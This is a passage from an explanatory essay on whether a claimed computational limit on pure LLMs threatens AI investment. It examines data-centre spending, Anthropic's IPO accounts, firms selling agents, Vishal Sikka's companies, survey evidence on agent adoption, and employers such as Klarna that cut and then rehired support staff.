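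Suppose a serious accident at a nuclear plant would cost $100 billion. An agent that saved at most $72 per control decision, as in the earlier example, would be worth using only if it caused such an accident less than about once in 1.4 billion decisions. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate would take more than four billion trials without an accident. Human operators can't demonstrate such a rate by testing either. Plants also rely on automatic shutdown systems, so most mistakes by an operator or an agent would not lead to an accident. But an average cost is a poor guide when a single loss could bankrupt the company and harm people who had no say in the decision, so Sikka's advice to forget about agents in this role is sound. The plant could still have an agent draft routine maintenance reports if an engineer checked each one before anybody acted on it.

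## What the limit means for investment in AI

Premise 7 is that AI spending will fail if it depends on agents doing valuable office work. But different bets on AI require quite different things from agents. A data centre owner needs customers to rent its computers for any purpose, while an employer that dismisses its invoice clerks needs agents that can process invoices, including unusual ones.

| Who makes the bet | What has to happen for it to pay | Effect of a limit on pure LLMs |
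|---|---|---|
| Owners of data centres and chips | Customers buy enough computing at a high enough price | Little direct effect, and possibly more demand |
| Companies that build models | Revenue grows faster than the cost of computing | Slower growth in a few fields |
| Firms that sell agents | Customers pay more for finished work than it costs to produce | Higher costs for tools and checks |
| Employers that cut staff | Agents take over nearly all the work by the time the staff leave | Little, except in jobs that need exact answers to very hard problems |

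A limit on pure LLMs would make an investment fail outright only if the investment relied on an LLM working alone on a task too large for it. An airline that replaced its scheduling software with a chatbot would be making such an investment. More often, the limit means paying for extra reasoning, tools or checks.

### Data centres and chips

The largest sums are going into buildings and equipment. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to about $1.3 trillion in future leases, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion in other orders, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion.

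This total is only a rough measure of investment in agents. It mixes short-term orders with decades of rent, and each company reports its figures differently. Some of the money is for things other than data centres, such as content deals at Alphabet and Amazon.

Annual spending is easier to interpret. In July, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) put big technology companies' 2026 spending at $745 billion. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. If what they buy lasts five years on average, $745 billion of purchases must bring in about $149 billion a year to recover the price, before the owners pay for electricity or earn any return.

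Agents don't have to bring in all of that. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told analysts that the company was investing in its core business as well as in newer AI projects. Meta's core business is advertising, where AI models help choose which adverts people see. The Sikkas' argument has no bearing on whether this use of AI makes money.

For the part that does depend on agents, a limit on each forward pass could increase sales of computing. Suppose extra reasoning and checks raise the computing cost of an average job from $1 to $1.60. A data centre's sales then rise by 60% if customers order as many jobs as before. Sales fall below the old level only if customers drop more than 37.5% of the jobs.

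Checks can also reduce the computing needed for each correct result. In the tests of GPT-6 Astra on long chains of arithmetic, each correct chain took about 25 model calls on average with checks and 31 without. The difference is larger in practice, because without checks nobody would know which chains were correct.

Tools could reduce the demand for AI chips, because an agent that runs a short program needs far fewer tokens than one that writes out every step of a calculation. If agents mostly get round the limit by running programs, a company that built its data centres for very long reasoning may have bought too many chips. The limit would have contributed to that loss, but only because running programs was a cheaper way to do the work.

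Timing may matter more to these investors than what agents can eventually do. A developer that borrows $10 billion at 8% interest and waits three years for tenants owes about $12.6 billion before it earns anything. It could go bankrupt even if agents later did everything their makers had hoped.

According to Stanciuc, AI spending has pushed even Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover their investments. Oracle, which went negative before them, expects to turn positive again in 2028. The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the spending may never pay off. That warning doesn't depend on the Sikkas' theorem, because investments in AI can lose money even if the technology works.

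### The autumn fall in AI shares

The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026. It closed nearly 12% below its record of 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Shares in the chip makers Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices fell 9% and 17% in a day.

In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (The Korea Times, 2026), Reuters attributed the fall in tech stocks partly to politics. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and investors feared that this would slow data centre construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put around 30% of the US capacity planned for 2028 at risk. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, also linked the fall to voters' rejection of data centres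 two days earlier.

Another cause was that smaller data-centre companies found it harder to raise money after interest rates rose in late summer. The cost of insuring against a default by one of them, CoreWeave, reached a record high. Shares in CoreWeave and its competitor Nebius had fallen by half or more since 6 October.

Reuters also reported worries about the return on the enormous sums going into AI. Of the causes, this is the closest to the Sikkas' argument, since an investor who doubts that agents work will also doubt the return. But an investor who thinks agents work well could have the same worry if they believe too many companies are building data centres for them. Ted Parkhill of Incline Investment Management told Reuters that AI would transform the world in the long run but that not every AI-related share was "currently priced appropriately".

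Neither Reuters nor Oreskovic attributed the fall to a limit on what agents can compute. The timing also makes that explanation unlikely. The Sikkas' paper was nearly 16 months old by then, and the Nasdaq had set its record almost nine months after Wired and other outlets covered the paper. The fall isn't evidence that investors had come to believe the theorem, but the record doesn't show that the theorem is harmless either, because investors can be slow to notice a problem.

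Two weeks later, Anthropic went public on a day when major US indexes fell to seven-month lows. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that the shares closed at just over $97, above the offer price of $83. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in what CBS News (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, described as the largest initial public offering in history. The price had reached almost $115 earlier in the day, so buyers disagreed about what the company was worth. Investors' enthusiasm that day is no better a test of the theorem than their panic two weeks earlier.

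### Companies that build models

The detailed accounts Anthropic had to publish before selling shares to the public give a much clearer view of the investment in models. The table combines figures from *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Stan, Franzen, 2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

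| Anthropic | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, all of 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion |
| Run-rate revenue at the end of October 2026 | about $81 billion |
| Operating loss, first half of 2026 | $693 million |
| Purchase and lease commitments | $900.9 billion |
| Part of those commitments falling due by the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion |

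Run-rate revenue is roughly what a company would earn in a year if it kept selling at its latest pace. The operating loss leaves out a much larger accounting loss. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, of which $72.4 billion came mainly from convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value as Anthropic did, and the company had to record the increase as a loss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash over the same period.

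A fixed computational limit on every LLM would also apply to the ones customers already pay for. Anthropic earned its current revenue despite any such limit, so the limit could threaten the company's growth but cannot show that its present sales are an illusion. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst said the biggest driver of growth was Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. Because it runs programs as well as writing them, Claude Code is not a pure LLM in Vishal Sikka's sense.

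Anthropic still needs to grow. If the $451.6 billion in commitments falls due evenly between November 2026 and the end of 2030, Anthropic will owe about $108 billion a year, more than its run-rate revenue. Its other operating expenses were about $8 billion in the first half of 2026, or $16 billion a year. Revenue would have to rise by about half to cover both, even if those other expenses didn't increase.

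That is a modest target for a company growing this fast. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, run-rate revenue rose by $10 billion in October, and at that pace it would pass the target within five months. But the payments may well be larger in later years, and other expenses will almost certainly rise. In the third quarter, growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss.

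Franzen reports that 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from usage charges, and that much of its revenue has no long-term commitment behind it. But Anthropic may have to pay for computing capacity for years even if it doesn't use it. One equipment lease will cost about $125.2 billion over five years. If customers found a cheaper model, Anthropic could be in serious trouble even if what LLMs can do stayed the same.

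Charging for usage also means customers pay for many of the extra tokens a limit makes necessary. If an agent tries a job three times, the customer pays for all three attempts. This pricing protects the model company only while customers think the finished job is worth the total price.

The limit matters more to Anthropic's long-term plans. The company hopes to have millions of copies of Claude working independently on assignments that can last for weeks. A price of $83 a share valued the company at more than $1.4 trillion, over 17 times its run-rate revenue, so investors were paying for a good deal of work that Claude doesn't yet do. The Sikkas' argument would be a strong reason to sell if most of that future work consisted of finding provably optimal schedules or verifying every state of enormous systems, but most office work doesn't, and agents can use specialised software for much of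 the work that does.

In its filing, Anthropic describes more practical business obstacles. It says human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems. It is also unsure when an agent's actions legally bind the company using it, and whether contracts that limit liability will be enforceable. Slow review makes each job more expensive, and uncertain liability may stop a cautious company from giving the job to an agent at all.

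Investments in models and data centres are also connected. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, and both supply it with computing power. A group including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices agreed to put $26 billion into Anthropic's share offering, according to the Milwaukee Sun. If Anthropic's sales fell, both its suppliers' income and the value of their investments would fall.

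### Firms that sell agents

Some firms turn the model companies' models into products that employers use for particular jobs. They include established software companies, such as ServiceNow, and start-ups. Venture investors, who buy stakes in young companies, invested about $430 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the accounting firm EY.

A limit on pure LLMs raises these firms' costs, because they have to build the tools and checks that overcome it. It also gives them something to sell, because customers would have little reason to pay them if a bare model rented directly from OpenAI or Anthropic could do every job correctly.

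The profits of firms that sell work done by AI agents can depend on small changes in the agents' reliability. Suppose a firm charges $20 to process an insurance claim. It spends $4 per claim on the model and $3 on checks, and 10% of claims go to a person, who costs $100 each time. The average cost is $17, so the firm makes $3 per claim. If 15% of claims need a person, the agent still handles 85% of them, but the average cost rises to $22 and the firm loses $2 per claim.

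### Sikka's own companies

When the paper appeared in July 2025, Vishal Sikka was running Vianai, which sells AI systems to companies. In June 2026, he launched Hang Ten Systems, which builds and runs business software with agents that write code, as co-founder and chief executive. Channel Dive reports that Hang Ten raised $32 million from investors including the venture capital firms Mayfield and Aramco Ventures. Its clients include the healthcare company Fresenius and Siemens Energy.

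This business is consistent with the distinction the paper's senior author drew for Wired between a pure LLM and the larger system around it, even though news outlets used the paper to dismiss agents. For example, an agent can write a payroll program once, and an ordinary computer, which the limit doesn't affect, can then run it every month.

Checking the program is harder to reconcile with the paper. Sikka and Sikka single out software verification as a task that can be beyond an LLM, and Hang Ten needs to know that its software is correct. It can check the software with tests, conventional verification programs and human engineers. In a blog post quoted by Channel Dive, Sikka mentions a "bench" of experts who support the agents, along with a library of reusable skills. How well this works will depend on how much checking the experts have to do themselves.

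The amount of human work also determines whether Hang Ten is a good investment. Mayfield told the news site TechCrunch that Hang Ten could grow faster than its workforce. If every new client needs as many engineers as the last, it will be closer to an ordinary consulting firm with better tools. It could still be profitable, but it wouldn't grow as its investors expect.

Sikka has a financial interest in the distinction between pure LLMs and larger systems. Vianai and Hang Ten both benefit if customers believe that an LLM alone is unsafe for serious work but that an expert company can make it dependable. The evidence on agents that run programs supports the distinction, but his financial interest is a reason to judge his claims by that evidence rather than by his experience in the industry.

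Sikka and his lead investor also offer a different explanation for why companies are disappointed with AI. In *Rebuilding Enterprise Software for the Agentic Era* (Chaddha, 2026), which Sikka co-signed, they write that most large companies are taking on AI's costs and risks without getting the benefit. They say changing business software has long been slow and expensive because companies have to configure, customise and test off-the-shelf products. They don't mention a computational limit. The post is a sales pitch and gives no figures, but it shows that Sikka himself sees plenty of room for agents in business.

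AI vendors have the opposite interest, since they lose sales if customers conclude that agents can't work. ServiceNow defended its agents by pointing to its long operating experience, which doesn't measure how often the agents are right. OpenAI, whose researchers argued that hallucinations are avoidable, plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. Anthropic's risk disclosures are somewhat different. Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk in its prospectus, so its lawyers have a reason to list even unlikely problems.

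### How far companies use agents

Anthropic's accounts are good evidence that companies are paying for AI. Franzen reports that more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million in the 12 months to the end of September 2026, and about 250 of them at least $10 million. But a company can spend a million dollars on trials it later abandons. Some customers also use Claude inside products they sell to others, so their spending is weak evidence about their own office work.

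Surveys measure use more directly, though their results date quickly. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries in June and July 2025. Of these, 23% said their organisation was expanding its use of an agent system in at least one part of the business, and another 39% said theirs had begun to experiment with agents. No more than 10% reported expanding use in any single function, such as marketing or finance. Only 39% reported that AI had any effect on their organisation's operating profit.

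These figures show that agents were still far from running most offices in mid-2025. They can't show whether that was because the agents were poor or because companies were slow to adopt them. Much stronger models have come out since. The respondents were describing their own employers, and some may not have known what other departments were doing.

People can misjudge how AI affects even their own work. METR, which also measures time horizons, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The trial was small and the tools are now old, so the slowdown may not apply today. But the programmers' misjudgement is a good reason for a company to time the work instead of asking staff whether they feel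 more productive.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant raised the number of problems its users solved per hour by about 15% on average. Less experienced workers gained much more than that, while the most experienced gained little. Workers could ignore bad suggestions, so the assistant was useful even though no one would have trusted it to answer customers alone.

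Companies give up on agents for several reasons, and a better model would not fix all of them:

| Kind of failure | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The agent has every file it needs but chooses the wrong method | A better model or a suitable tool |
| Data | The agent uses last year's price list | Better records |
| Process | The agent drafts a contract in minutes, but approval still takes two weeks | A change in how the company works |
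| Price | The agent costs more than the employee's time | A cheaper model or less text to reread |
| Trust | Nobody knows who would pay for a serious mistake | Clear contracts, insurance and a record of results |

The Sikkas' limit could cause only failures of capability, and probably few of those, because agents more often fail by choosing a poor strategy or lacking specialist knowledge. In June 2025 Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. It cited rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate control of risks, not a computational limit.

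### Employers that cut staff

An employer that dismisses people before agents can do their work makes the riskiest bet of the four. A data-centre owner can find other tenants, and a model company can sell to other industries, but an employer whose agent fails at a job has to find someone to do it straight away.

An employer can also misjudge how many people it still needs if it looks only at the share of tasks an agent completes. Suppose an agent answers 80% of the calls to a support centre, as promised. If each of the other calls takes staff four times as long, those calls account for half of the staff's original workload. A company that cut 80% of its staff would then have less than half the people it needed.

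Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became the best-known example of an employer that changed course. In early 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost, which had lowered the quality of its service, and was recruiting people again. Klarna kept the assistant for simpler requests.

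In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank said the system reduced the number of calls to its staff. The workers' union said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August, the bank reversed the cuts and apologised to the workers.

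Both cases are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence of what agents in late 2026 could do in the same jobs. Neither company came near the Sikkas' limit, because looking up a refund or explaining a bank charge takes very little computation. Commonwealth Bank could have discovered its mistake by counting calls for a few more weeks before it announced any cuts.
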